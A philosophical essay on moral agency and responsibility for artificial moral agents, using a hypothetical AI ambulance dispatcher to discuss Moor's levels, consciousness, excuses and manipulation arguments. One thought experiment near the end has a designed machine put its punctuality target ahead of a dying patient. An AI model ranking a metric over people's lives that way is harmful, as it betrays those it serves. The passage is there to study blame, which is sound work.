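# Moral Standards and Responsibility for Artificial Moral Agents

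## What is meant by a moral agent, a moral standard and responsibility

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without a human deciding each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the first publications in machine ethics, the field that studies such machines, to the early 2000s. Much of the field deals with which moral principles engineers should build into a machine. A separate dispute is about what people may expect of the machine once it is built. Some philosophers hold that a machine with the right kind of mind could be a moral agent as humans are, perhaps a better one. If so, people need to know whether to judge it by the standards they apply to each other or by stricter ones, and who is responsible when it errs.

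### The dispatcher

In a hypothetical case, an emergency call centre hands its dispatching over to a machine. Two calls come in when only one ambulance is free. The machine sends it to the less urgent call, and the other patient dies. Human dispatchers make this error in 2 of 100 such cases, and the machine makes it in 1 of 100.

Over 10,000 such cases, humans would misdirect about 200 ambulances and the machine about 100. These rates don't show whether the machine's 100 errors are among the 200 that humans would have made. A human dispatcher might have saved some of the people who die because of the machine's errors.

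The case is slightly ahead of current practice. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres (911 centres) are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who answered wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

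### Four levels of ethical agent

Whether the dispatching machine counts as a moral agent depends on how demanding the definition is. The usual starting point is a four-level scale that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and explained for general readers in 2009.

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* defines an ethical-impact agent as one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is an ethical-impact agent if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. An example is the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is too close, which responds somewhat like a reflex. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's examples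 are the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three built-in laws before they act. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also makes ethical judgements, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something).

Dispatching software could belong to several of these levels. A program that sounds an alarm when a call has waited too long is an implicit ethical agent. The machine in the example needs to be an explicit ethical agent, because it has to compare the needs of two strangers and choose between them. Moor imagined a similar machine, a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first. He thought it might do so more competently and fairly than people had.

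The levels are not sharply separated. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that one machine can be of several kinds at once. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, fairly complain that he never defines a moral agent, so one can still argue about whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Part of the problem is that "agent" has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent in the thin sense is anything that does something, while an agent in the thick sense can be blamed and praised. Calling the dispatching machine an artificial moral agent does not imply that it is an agent in the thick sense, so whether it is also responsible is a separate question.

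The dispute over standards concerns explicit ethical agents and whether any of them could become full ones. Nobody proposes to blame simpler devices, such as watches. Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research because they are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist, though in 2009 he still thought them futuristic. They seem less futuristic now that language models will give a moral judgement, with reasons, on request. It is debatable whether such a model acts on ethical principles or merely in line with them, and whether a moral agent must be conscious.

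### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the patient's death may have several meanings. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish them using a laboratory accident. A fly gets into a scientist's eye, she stumbles, a glass tube of toxin breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths. If she instead belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which makes her a rightful candidate for disapproval or punishment even if no one punishes her. Responsibility can also refer to the duties of her role, such as checking the tubes for cracks, which she had to do whether or not an accident occurred.

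The dispatching machine is at least causally responsible for the death. Moor attributes only this kind of responsibility to robots that are not full ethical agents. He writes that people can hold such a robot causally responsible and then repair it so that it acts better in future.

Moral responsibility requires some causal involvement, though that alone is not enough. Lauwaert and Oimann interpret this requirement broadly. If the scientist was following an order, they hold the person who gave it morally responsible too. On that reading, several people could be morally responsible for what the machine does: the developer who built it, the deployer who put it into service (here the call centre) and, if there is one, the user who directs it in the particular case, such as a supervisor on the night shift.

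Being answerable means owing an explanation. The dead patient's family, for example, can ask why the ambulance went elsewhere. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that people who use AI to make decisions owe reasons to those whom the decisions affect. He assumes that only humans can be responsible, so in his view a person always owes the explanation. That person may have done nothing wrong. A supervisor can owe the family an account of the night's events even if it shows that nobody was at fault.

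Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. A court might order the call centre to compensate the family even if everyone there had been careful. A machine could therefore be among the causes of a death that a supervisor must explain and the city pays for, even though nobody deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap when blame nevertheless seems appropriate.

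### Control, knowledge and excuses

Philosophers usually hold that an agent is morally responsible for an action if and only if the action originates in the agent and the agent is not ignorant of what they are doing. Coeckelbergh traces both conditions to Aristotle.

Many philosophers think an agent can meet the control condition even if they could not have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the most influential account of this type is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's. On their account, control requires reasons-responsiveness, which means that the process in the agent that produced the action responds to reasons, including moral ones. A person under hypnosis lacks control because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were. The process need not respond to every good reason, but its responses must form an intelligible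 pattern, so that someone who takes one reason as sufficient also takes a stronger one as sufficient.

For the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) has a useful example. John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be to blame, it seems he must have been aware of four things:

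- what he was doing (starting the treadmill with Mary on it)
- its moral significance
- its likely consequences
- that he had an alternative, such as leaving the button alone

Philosophers disagree about each of these. On consequences, some hold that John must have believed that exactly this kind of injury might follow, while others think it enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters a good deal for the dispatcher, because a developer who has seen the test results knows that about one such case in a hundred will go wrong, but not which patient it will affect.

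An excuse is a fact that removes or lessens blame for a wrong act, typically by showing that the agent lacked sufficient knowledge or control. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he did not know what he was doing. If he pressed it because someone held a gun to his head, he knew what he was doing but did not act freely. A human dispatcher whose caller described a heart attack as indigestion has an excuse based on lack of knowledge.

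Most philosophers think ignorance excuses an agent only when it is not the agent's fault. John loses his excuse, or much of it, if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a sign that explained the button. He is then to blame for Mary's arm because he was to blame for staying ignorant. The same reasoning applies to the people who make or use a machine. EMS1 reports that a 2019 memo in Seattle warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the warning went unaddressed before the fire department began using the technology. Given this memo, officials could hardly plead ignorance if software misjudged a call because of the caller's accent.

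Excuses are easy to confuse with justifications, which show that the act was not wrong. Notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 34* explain that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used self-defence to mark the contrast. Killing is usually wrong but is not wrong in self-defence, whereas someone who acts in ignorance has still done wrong. If the road to the more urgent patient was impassable because of flooding, the dispatcher was justified in sending the ambulance elsewhere.

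An exemption, by contrast, concerns the agent. Very young children are exempt from blame because nobody can reasonably demand better of them, whatever they did. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped much of the modern debate, observed that people stop resenting someone they see this way and treat them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Moor takes nearly the same attitude to the faulty robot. Any inquiry into the dispatcher would be bound to hear that the machine could not have known, but this remark is ambiguous. It offers an excuse if the machine is a responsible agent, but only describes a limit of the equipment if nobody could blame the machine in the first place.

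### Two kinds of standard

The word "standard" also has two meanings. People use a conduct standard to judge whether a past act was right, wrong, excused or blameworthy. A permission standard is the level of safety, reliability or transparency an agent must reach before it may act at all.

Moor made a closely related distinction between judging how well a machine decides and working out whether to use it. He wrote that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. He had already addressed whether to use such machines in a 1979 article, "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?"

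Dispatching already has at least the beginnings of permission standards. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help as high-risk. Lawmakers have postponed the resulting obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, according to RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a vendor's blog post. In Seattle, experts want the fire department to suspend its system until a public evaluation is complete. One can support that demand without thinking the software has done anything blameworthy.

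Holding humans and machines to the same conduct standard is therefore consistent with asking more of machines before letting them act. People do much the same with pilots and motorists. Pilots need far more training and testing to fly an airliner than motorists need to get a driving licence. But if a pilot and a motorist each cause a crash because a manufacturer hid a fault in an instrument, both have an equally good excuse.

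The dispatcher example shows how this could work. Suppose the city will let a machine dispatch only if it errs in no more than 1 of 200 such cases, although it still employs humans who err in 4 of 200. A machine that errs in 2 of 200 would be barred, even though it errs half as often as the humans. The city would need to defend this stricter permission standard for machines. But when it looks back at the patient who died, it can still ask the same questions about the machine's decision as it would about a human's: what information was available at the time, whether there was a quick way to get more, and whether the choice was reasonable given that information. The city can't answer these questions from the error rate, because how often an agent errs doesn't determine whether a particular error was excusable.

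The parity claim is about conduct. It holds that people should not judge an artificial agent more strictly than a human in the same situation if the agent has the morally relevant capacities. It does not imply that such a machine should go into service on the same terms as a newly hired dispatcher, so machines' need for more testing than people is not in itself a reason to reject the claim.

### Questions the case raises

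- Is the dispatching machine something that people could properly blame, or only something to repair?
- Does it matter that someone chose its values and built them in?
- Could engineers give it a conscience like a human one, and would it then avoid the moral failures of human dispatchers or acquire failures of its own?
- Should an inquiry into this death compare the machine with a careful human dispatcher, or expect more of it?
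- Is half the human error rate good enough to put the machine in charge of ambulances, and must it also be able to show how it reached its decisions?
- Whom would the family and the public in fact blame?
- If the developer, the call centre and the supervisor all took reasonable care, is anyone morally responsible for the death?
- Who has to pay?

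## What a machine would need to be a moral agent

Whether people could properly blame the dispatching machine depends on what moral agency requires. Some philosophers think a moral agent only has to behave in certain ways, while others think it must respond to moral reasons or be able to feel. To help separate these requirements, suppose one of the human dispatchers is a psychopath. He is intelligent and knows the rules but feels no guilt, remorse or sympathy. He sends the only ambulance to the less urgent call because the other caller swore at him, and the other patient dies. Many people would blame him without hesitation, so anyone whose account of moral agency exempts him from blame needs to explain why.

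### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give the least demanding account. They set three criteria for being an agent, all of which the dispatching machine could meet:

- Interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus. When a new call arrives, the machine reorders its queue.
- Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus. On a quiet night, the machine moves an idle ambulance across town.
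- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state. After missing several strokes, the machine starts to give slurred speech more weight.

Dispatching software with fixed rules would fail the third criterion. Whether something meets the criteria also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A supervisor who sees only calls and ambulances would say the machine has changed its rules about slurred speech. An engineer who can also see the learning program might say it followed one unchanging rule for adjusting weights. The machine could therefore be an agent at the supervisor's level but not at the engineer's.

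For the moral part, Floridi and Sanders propose a threshold defined on features the observer can see. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that a less urgent call must never get an ambulance ahead of a more urgent one. A single error would then make the machine evil, and its human colleagues would get the same verdict even though they err twice as often. The psychopath would also get the same verdict as a conscientious dispatcher who misheard a symptom. A more lenient threshold would classify fewer of them as evil, but it still couldn't distinguish malice from a mistake if the observer recorded only where the ambulances went.

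This need not be a problem for Floridi and Sanders, because they separate accountability from responsibility. In their terms, an agent is accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also has the relevant intentional states, such as an intention to harm. They call this view "mind-less morality". It lets them count animals and organisations as moral agents too, and they accept the much larger class of moral agents as its main drawback.

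Critics object that the three criteria allow a machine to do evil without being responsible for it. An email filter that learns from what its owner deletes could meet all three, and it may have done evil if it discards a letter from a hospital, but nobody could sensibly blame it. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) points out that tornadoes also operate without human help. She argues that anyone who identifies something as a moral agent has already accepted that people can evaluate it as responsible.

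The disagreement is partly about words, since what Floridi and Sanders call accountability is close to causal responsibility. Their notion helps trace which part of a complicated system produced a harm, but it doesn't help the dead patient's family decide whether to resent the machine, and it leaves open what the designers must answer for. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replies to them, using the same levels of abstraction to show differences between humans and computers. It asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could ever become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

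### Why blame might require consciousness

Many philosophers think that the missing ingredient is consciousness. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour, which means that others may judge that behaviour by moral standards.
2. Accountability requires the capacity to choose freely and the capacity to know right from wrong.
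3. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
4. Therefore, nothing that lacks consciousness is a moral agent.

Himma regards the first step as fairly uncontroversial and the second as the general view. To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If an attacker injects someone with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger, the victim does not freely choose to lash out. To know right from wrong, an agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must also be able to notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

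Current language models can do much of this, at least in writing, so the argument depends mostly on the third step. Himma says it is reasonable to think that both capacities presuppose consciousness. He also supports his conclusion with a separate argument, that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational only towards beings that can experience states like pride and shame. This second argument works only if blame is pointless when it can't make anyone feel ashamed.

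The argument needs to be more precise, as the case of a psychopath shows. He is conscious, chose freely and could recite the rules he broke. If blame requires a capacity for shame in particular, he may not be blameworthy. But if any conscious state of this general kind is enough, such as pride, he is a moral agent, since he might well feel proud of himself.

Véliz tries to explain why feeling matters. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person that behaves the same way but has no experiences. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity and respects or violates rights, but feels no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. She grants that such a creature could do good and harm, as the weather can, but denies that it could be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are like moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

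Véliz argues that an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. It need not have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But nothing matters to an entity that has never felt anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached, so it can't act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not its reason, because it is only carrying out an instruction. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category. If she is right, an unconscious dispatching machine is not even an explicit ethical agent, however well it ranks the calls.

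She adds that instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then more exceptions. Machines that follow lists of rules do face this difficulty, but so would a conscious dispatcher who read every decision off a card.

Véliz also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That fairly described the programs she had in mind in 2021, which chose job candidates or estimated the risk that someone would commit a crime. It fits language models less well, since they often change an answer when a user gives them an argument, and they decline some tasks on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that a model which feels nothing isn't really moved by the argument, but then her case would rest entirely on the claim about feeling.

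Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. They can discuss moral arguments, and some have high IQs, but she thinks their lack of moral emotions leaves them unable to appreciate morality. Yet psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, and the capacity for these is her minimum definition of sentience. Elsewhere she says that a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough to act as a competent moral agent. If psychopaths, who have that sense, still fall short, they must lack something more specific, such as sympathy, and their case doesn't show what sentience by itself contributes.

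Véliz is more worried about the practical effects of treating algorithms as moral agents, because the people who design, commission and supervise them may then escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about what one says in public, but it doesn't determine whether a given machine is a moral agent. Blaming one party also doesn't always excuse another, since both the person who gives a wrongful order and the person who carries it out can be to blame.

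### Responding to reasons without feeling anything

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues instead that a moral agent does not need phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as how pain feels. She accepts that it needs access consciousness, which means only that the contents of its mental states are available for uses such as memory and reasoning. She takes the capacities that moral agency requires and asks whether each could exist without any feeling.

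The first requirement is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. Moral concepts are harder to have without feelings, because pain seems to be one of them. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when someone else is suffering. An agent with only this concept could still know that people want pain to stop, that it affects how they act and that causing it is bad.

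In Semler's account, responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts, and one could test the dispatching machine for each. It must identify the morally relevant facts, such as that one caller's father has stopped breathing. It must treat this fact as a reason to send him the ambulance. And its decision must depend on such facts, so that it would send the ambulance elsewhere if he recovered and the other patient collapsed.

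Semler also requires moral understanding, because an agent could do all of this by following a rulebook without grasping the reasons for the rules. She uses a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Roughly, an agent understands why something is wrong if it can follow someone else's explanation, give one in its own words, and reason correctly about similar cases. None of these abilities obviously involves feeling.

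Véliz can answer that people reason well about other people's pain only because they have felt some of their own. Semler doubts that this experience explains the ability. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand why it would be wrong to harm one. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, either. But everyone in these examples is conscious, which weakens them as evidence. Semler admits this and says that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

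She therefore claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who need to explain how some acquaintance with pain could help an agent understand morality in general, including what is wrong with breaking a harmless promise. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't settle whether an unconscious moral agent is possible.

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One objection is that people arguably do know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions nobody can check. For example, whether a painting is a genuine Vermeer depends on who painted it, even if no evidence survives. Gudmunsen replies to both objections by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose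 consciousness is much more uncertain. This answers the first objection better than the second.

On this kind of account, Semler suggests, the psychopath may simply be a bad moral agent, who understands moral concepts and doesn't care. Alternatively, he may fail to be a moral agent because of other deficits, since psychopaths often govern themselves poorly in ways that could impair their response to reasons. Either way, his lack of felt sympathy doesn't settle whether he is a moral agent. We would want to know whether anything about the patient could have changed his mind. If he would have sent the ambulance to the right address only with a supervisor watching, he was responding to the risk of losing his job, which is not a moral reason.

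In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that current machines are not moral agents. She examines language models and systems that learn by trial and error, and argues that they can't act intentionally because they have no mental states, and that they have only minimal moral competence. Models have become much more capable since she submitted the thesis in January 2025, which may weaken her point about competence. But better performance alone does not refute the claim that these systems have no beliefs.

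### Relying on other people's verdicts

Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, which requires autonomy. Gudmunsen uses an imagined "moral decision machine" to argue that an artificial system could meet the first condition. But Gudmunsen argues that this machine, like many other artificial systems, would not be responsible because it relies on moral deference, taking its moral verdicts from others.

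Suppose a panel of doctors ranks thousands of pairs of emergency calls, and engineers install the rankings in the dispatching machine. Its choices then change with the facts as the panel's would. In that sense it responds to moral reasons, though indirectly, through the panel's judgments. But its only explanation for putting a patient who can't breathe ahead of one with a broken hip would be the ranking.

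This matters for praise as well as for blame. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz quotes, holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they act for the reasons that make it right. Sending the ambulance is right because the patient can't breathe, and the panel's say-so is at best evidence of that.

The objection is most convincing against a machine that looks up its verdicts. Humans also learn morality partly from other people's verdicts, and nobody thinks an adult defers to her parents each time she keeps a promise. A machine that learned from the panel would pass Hills's test of understanding if it could explain the rankings, extend them to kinds of call the panel never considered and point out where the panel had been inconsistent. It would then be hard to maintain that the machine was only deferring. Someone might still object that its designers had chosen its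 values, but that is the subject of manipulation arguments and does not depend on how well the machine understands those values.

### The place of a "merely cognitive" agent

A machine might have all the capacities that moral agency requires and still feel nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, calls such machines "merely cognitive moral agents" and asks what place they should have in the moral community. One appealing answer is that it should never matter whether a moral agent making a decision is conscious. We have no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors, so preferring a human doctor to an equally good machine looks like prejudice in favour of our own species.

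Semler calls this view Indifference and rejects it, though she doesn't claim that humans decide better. She points to two differences between humans and an unconscious machine. Humans have moral status, meaning that others can wrong them, but she assumes that the machine would have none. Humans also feel emotions, while the machine would have at most states that play the same role. Semler argues that these differences matter for decisions that involve certain relationships or forms of responsibility.

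In her thesis, she compares a mechanic with a military commander. A customer needs her car repaired and her claims considered, but not a mutual relationship with the mechanic. If the mechanic unfairly puts her at the back of the queue, she may be entitled to compensation, but it is far from clear that anyone must feel guilty. Soldiers, by contrast, need a commander who shares their situation and returns their trust.

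The dispatcher resembles the mechanic during the call, because the caller needs a quick and fair decision from someone they will probably never speak to again. The resemblance is weaker after a death, because the family may want someone to feel sincere remorse. Semler thinks people want this after an oil spill, even when the company has paid and reviewed its safety procedures. On her view, this counts in favour of a human dispatcher even if the machine is a moral agent and makes fewer errors. But it's hard to believe that the prospect of remorse could justify choosing human dispatchers, since that would double the number of misdirected ambulances and some of the patients would die.

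Semler also concludes that, since the machine would have no rights, people could reprogram it, destroy it or even punish it for things it hadn't done, whenever this gave the best results. This seems closer to the "managing" and "handling" that Strawson contrasted with resentment than to punishment. A merely cognitive agent could therefore be fully responsible for the patient's death while everyone still treated it as equipment. Behdadi and Munthe proposed in 2020 that philosophers stop asking whether machines are moral agents and ask instead how far to include them in human practices. Semler's cases suggest that answering the first question would leave much of the second open.

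### What blame could do to a machine

Himma's claim that it is irrational to censure something without consciousness depends on what censure is for. In "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson described resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness as reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show each other. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you resent it less. The psychopath's choice shows contempt for the patient, unlike the mistake of a dispatcher who misheard the caller.

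*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) starts from Strawson's approach and argues that some robots could meet the standard set by practices of blame and praise. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. Breaking the promise was wrong regardless of the friend's resentment, and the man already knew that. But the resentment stings, which makes him less likely to do it again. Gogoshin concludes that people are "programming one another", in the sense that blame and praise directly train behaviour but do not directly improve anyone's grasp of moral reasons.

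If that is all these practices require and produce, then a robot that reliably follows moral rules is responsible enough to belong to the moral community, and so is a psychopath who reliably behaves well because he dislikes disapproval. Gogoshin warns that any stricter standard would probably exclude many people who now belong. But Gogoshin places full moral autonomy higher on the scale and doesn't think good behaviour alone would earn a robot the rights that sentient beings may have.

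Gogoshin is probably right that many people behave well because they fear disapproval. But people's practices of blame seem to depend on more than behaviour. John's finger moved in the same way whether he knew that the button started the treadmill or mistook it for a light switch, yet only the mistake excuses him. Gogoshin answers that people can only infer what is in someone's mind from how they behave. That is true, but people can still care about the state of mind they infer, just as a doctor who infers measles from a rash cares about the disease.

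Tigard (2021) asks how people might hold machines responsible in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, and concedes that the result will differ from the robust responsibility they ascribe to each other. As Gogoshin explains, Tigard draws on a theory that distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. An act can be attributable to an agent because it reflects the agent's character. An agent can be answerable because it made a judgement about what to do, and accountable because it is capable of regard for others. A machine might be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. A psychopath's act might likewise express his cruelty and judgement even if he is incapable of regard for anyone.

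We can divide blame in the same way, by what people hope to achieve with it. One aim is correction, which doesn't require consciousness. If the dispatching machine undervalues slurred speech, engineers can retrain it. But correcting a machine successfully doesn't show that it was responsible, since people also correct clocks. Correction would be more like blame if the machine itself took the family's complaint as a reason to change how it ranked calls.

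A machine doesn't have to be conscious to answer for its decisions either. It must have weighed some considerations and be able to report them truthfully, not just compose a plausible story afterwards. Feelings add little to this ability, since even the psychopath could explain quite accurately why he sent the ambulance where he did.

It is less clear whether protesting to a machine makes sense. When the family protest, they want the dispatcher to recognise that the patient's life mattered. An agent of the kind Semler describes could recognise this, admit that it had done wrong and try to make amends. Véliz would say that it could only produce the right words, because nothing matters to it. The answer depends on which of them is right about moral understanding and, as with a human, on whether the machine disregarded the patient. If the caller had left out the crucial symptom, the family would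 have nothing to protest about.

Punishment can serve as a deterrent or retribution. Deterrence only requires an agent that changes its behaviour to avoid a penalty, which an unconscious machine with goals might do. Tigard notes that penalties would be less likely to deter a system more intelligent than humans. Retribution requires that the wrongdoer suffer, or at least lose something they care about. Véliz remarks that locking a robot in a cell would be a show rather than a punishment, because the robot doesn't value freedom. Experiments can test whether people want to punish machines anyway.

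Remorse also requires consciousness if people want someone to feel it. Semler discusses an argument by Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess that a corporation can do everything else a guilty person does, such as accepting fault, compensating the victims and changing what led to the wrong. She agrees, and expects the same of artificial moral agents, but thinks people sometimes care about the feeling itself. Himma's point about pride and shame therefore holds for remorse and retribution, but he would need a further argument to extend it to the other aims of blame.

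Semler's imagined machine could understand exactly why the family were angry, but nobody could make it suffer. The psychopath is almost the reverse, since he would suffer in prison but might never understand their anger. Someone who blames wrongdoers to get them to recognise a moral claim would do better to blame the machine than the psychopath.

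## Whether being designed removes responsibility

Suppose engineers build a dispatching machine with every capacity of a human dispatcher, including consciousness if moral agency requires it. It understands why patients matter and can change its mind when someone gives it a good reason. It also cares to some extent about the call centre's punctuality record, because its developers wanted it to. One night it must choose between a man with chest pain across the city, whom no ambulance could reach within the target time, and a woman with a broken wrist two streets away. It would have chosen the man if he had been unconscious. Because he is still talking, it sends the ambulance to the woman, which protects the record, and the man dies.

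A human dispatcher who did this for the same reason would be to blame. The machine differs from her only in that other people chose its values. Some philosophers think this difference removes its responsibility, and they rely on manipulation arguments. Other philosophers devised these arguments to show that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could be responsible even in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists deny it.

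### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's argument, which Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, sets out and defends, is about a Professor Plum who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum wants to kill her and approves of wanting to. His desire isn't irresistible, and he would have decided differently if some of his reasons had been different. He is often selfish but usually behaves morally when he has little to gain. He therefore meets the main conditions that compatibilists set for responsibility. Only the origin of his selfishness varies:

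- Case 1: Neuroscientists created Plum and can control his brain by radio. They press buttons just before he thinks about White, which makes his reasoning selfish.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to be selfish, but they can't control him afterwards.
- Case 3: Plum's family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to prevent it.
- Case 4: Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world and turned out equally selfish.

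The argument then runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in Case 1.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2, Cases 2 and 3, or Cases 3 and 4 is relevant to responsibility.
3. Therefore, Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. In a deterministic world, every wrongdoer is in the same position as Plum in Case 4.
5. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic world is morally responsible for doing wrong.

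An obvious objection to the second premise is that other people shape Plum on purpose in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Pereboom replies by imagining a device that formed by chance and affects Plum's brain just as the neuroscientists did. He thinks Plum still wouldn't be responsible, so the involvement of other people can't explain why Plum isn't responsible. In his view, the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does. Matheson thinks the argument works without this appeal to the best explanation but needs the case of the chance device.

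Other critics say that Plum isn't really acting in Case 1. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that someone under direct manipulation does not exercise intentional agency. Pereboom has since revised the case to meet such worries. In the version in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the neuroscientists intervene once, adding 15 "egoistic strength units" to Plum's reasoning, just enough to guarantee the killing. If Plum had just had an unexpectedly large pay rise, guaranteeing the killing would have taken 16 units, so he would have spared White. Pereboom compares the intervention to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from acting. The objection doesn't affect Case 2 anyway, where Plum's position is closer to that of a machine that its developers build and then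 leave to work alone.

### Mele's zygote argument

Alfred Mele's argument starts from a case like Case 2. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects it but notes that many consider it the strongest argument of this type. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe. From these she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about after careful thought. She makes the zygote. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, well informed and self-controlled, and he does what she planned. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument, which is in essence:

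1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly in origin from any other human zygote in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise and doesn't endorse the conclusion, which he has also weakened. According to *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), the original conclusion was that determinism destroys free will, while the revised one is only that the two don't occur together, whatever the reason.

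### Putting the dispatcher in Plum's place

The dispatching machine's concern for punctuality could have origins like those of Plum's selfishness. A supervisor might secretly increase it by remote link just before the machine compares the two calls. Developers might program it in at the start, or reward the machine for meeting targets until it has the same tendency. In the counterpart of Case 4, a human dispatcher comes to care about punctuality in the ordinary way. Anyone who accepts all of Pereboom's premises will conclude that none of these dispatchers is responsible if determinism is true. This conclusion applies equally to people and machines, so it is consistent with the parity claim.

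Anyone who excuses the machine but not the human has to accept that manipulation removes responsibility and find a relevant difference between manipulated agents and ordinary people. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr call this a soft-line reply to manipulation arguments. A hard-line reply is that the manipulated agent was responsible, and someone who accepts this about Ernie has little reason to deny that the machine is responsible too.

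Even a successful soft-line reply would not support judging machines more strictly than people, because it would give the machine an excuse that its human colleague lacks. Since the excuse would cover everything the machine ever did, it would work more like the exemption people grant to very young children.

### Whether an agent's past matters

Harry Frankfurt held a structural view, on which responsibility depends on how an agent's desires fit together when it acts. Roughly, an agent is responsible if the desire that moves it is one it wants to be moved by. How it came to have the desire is irrelevant, since, as Frankfurt writes in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On this view, if the machine considers its concern for punctuality and is content to act on it, it is responsible for the man's death, no matter who installed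 the concern. It would have a better excuse if it acted on the concern unwillingly, as some addicts take drugs.

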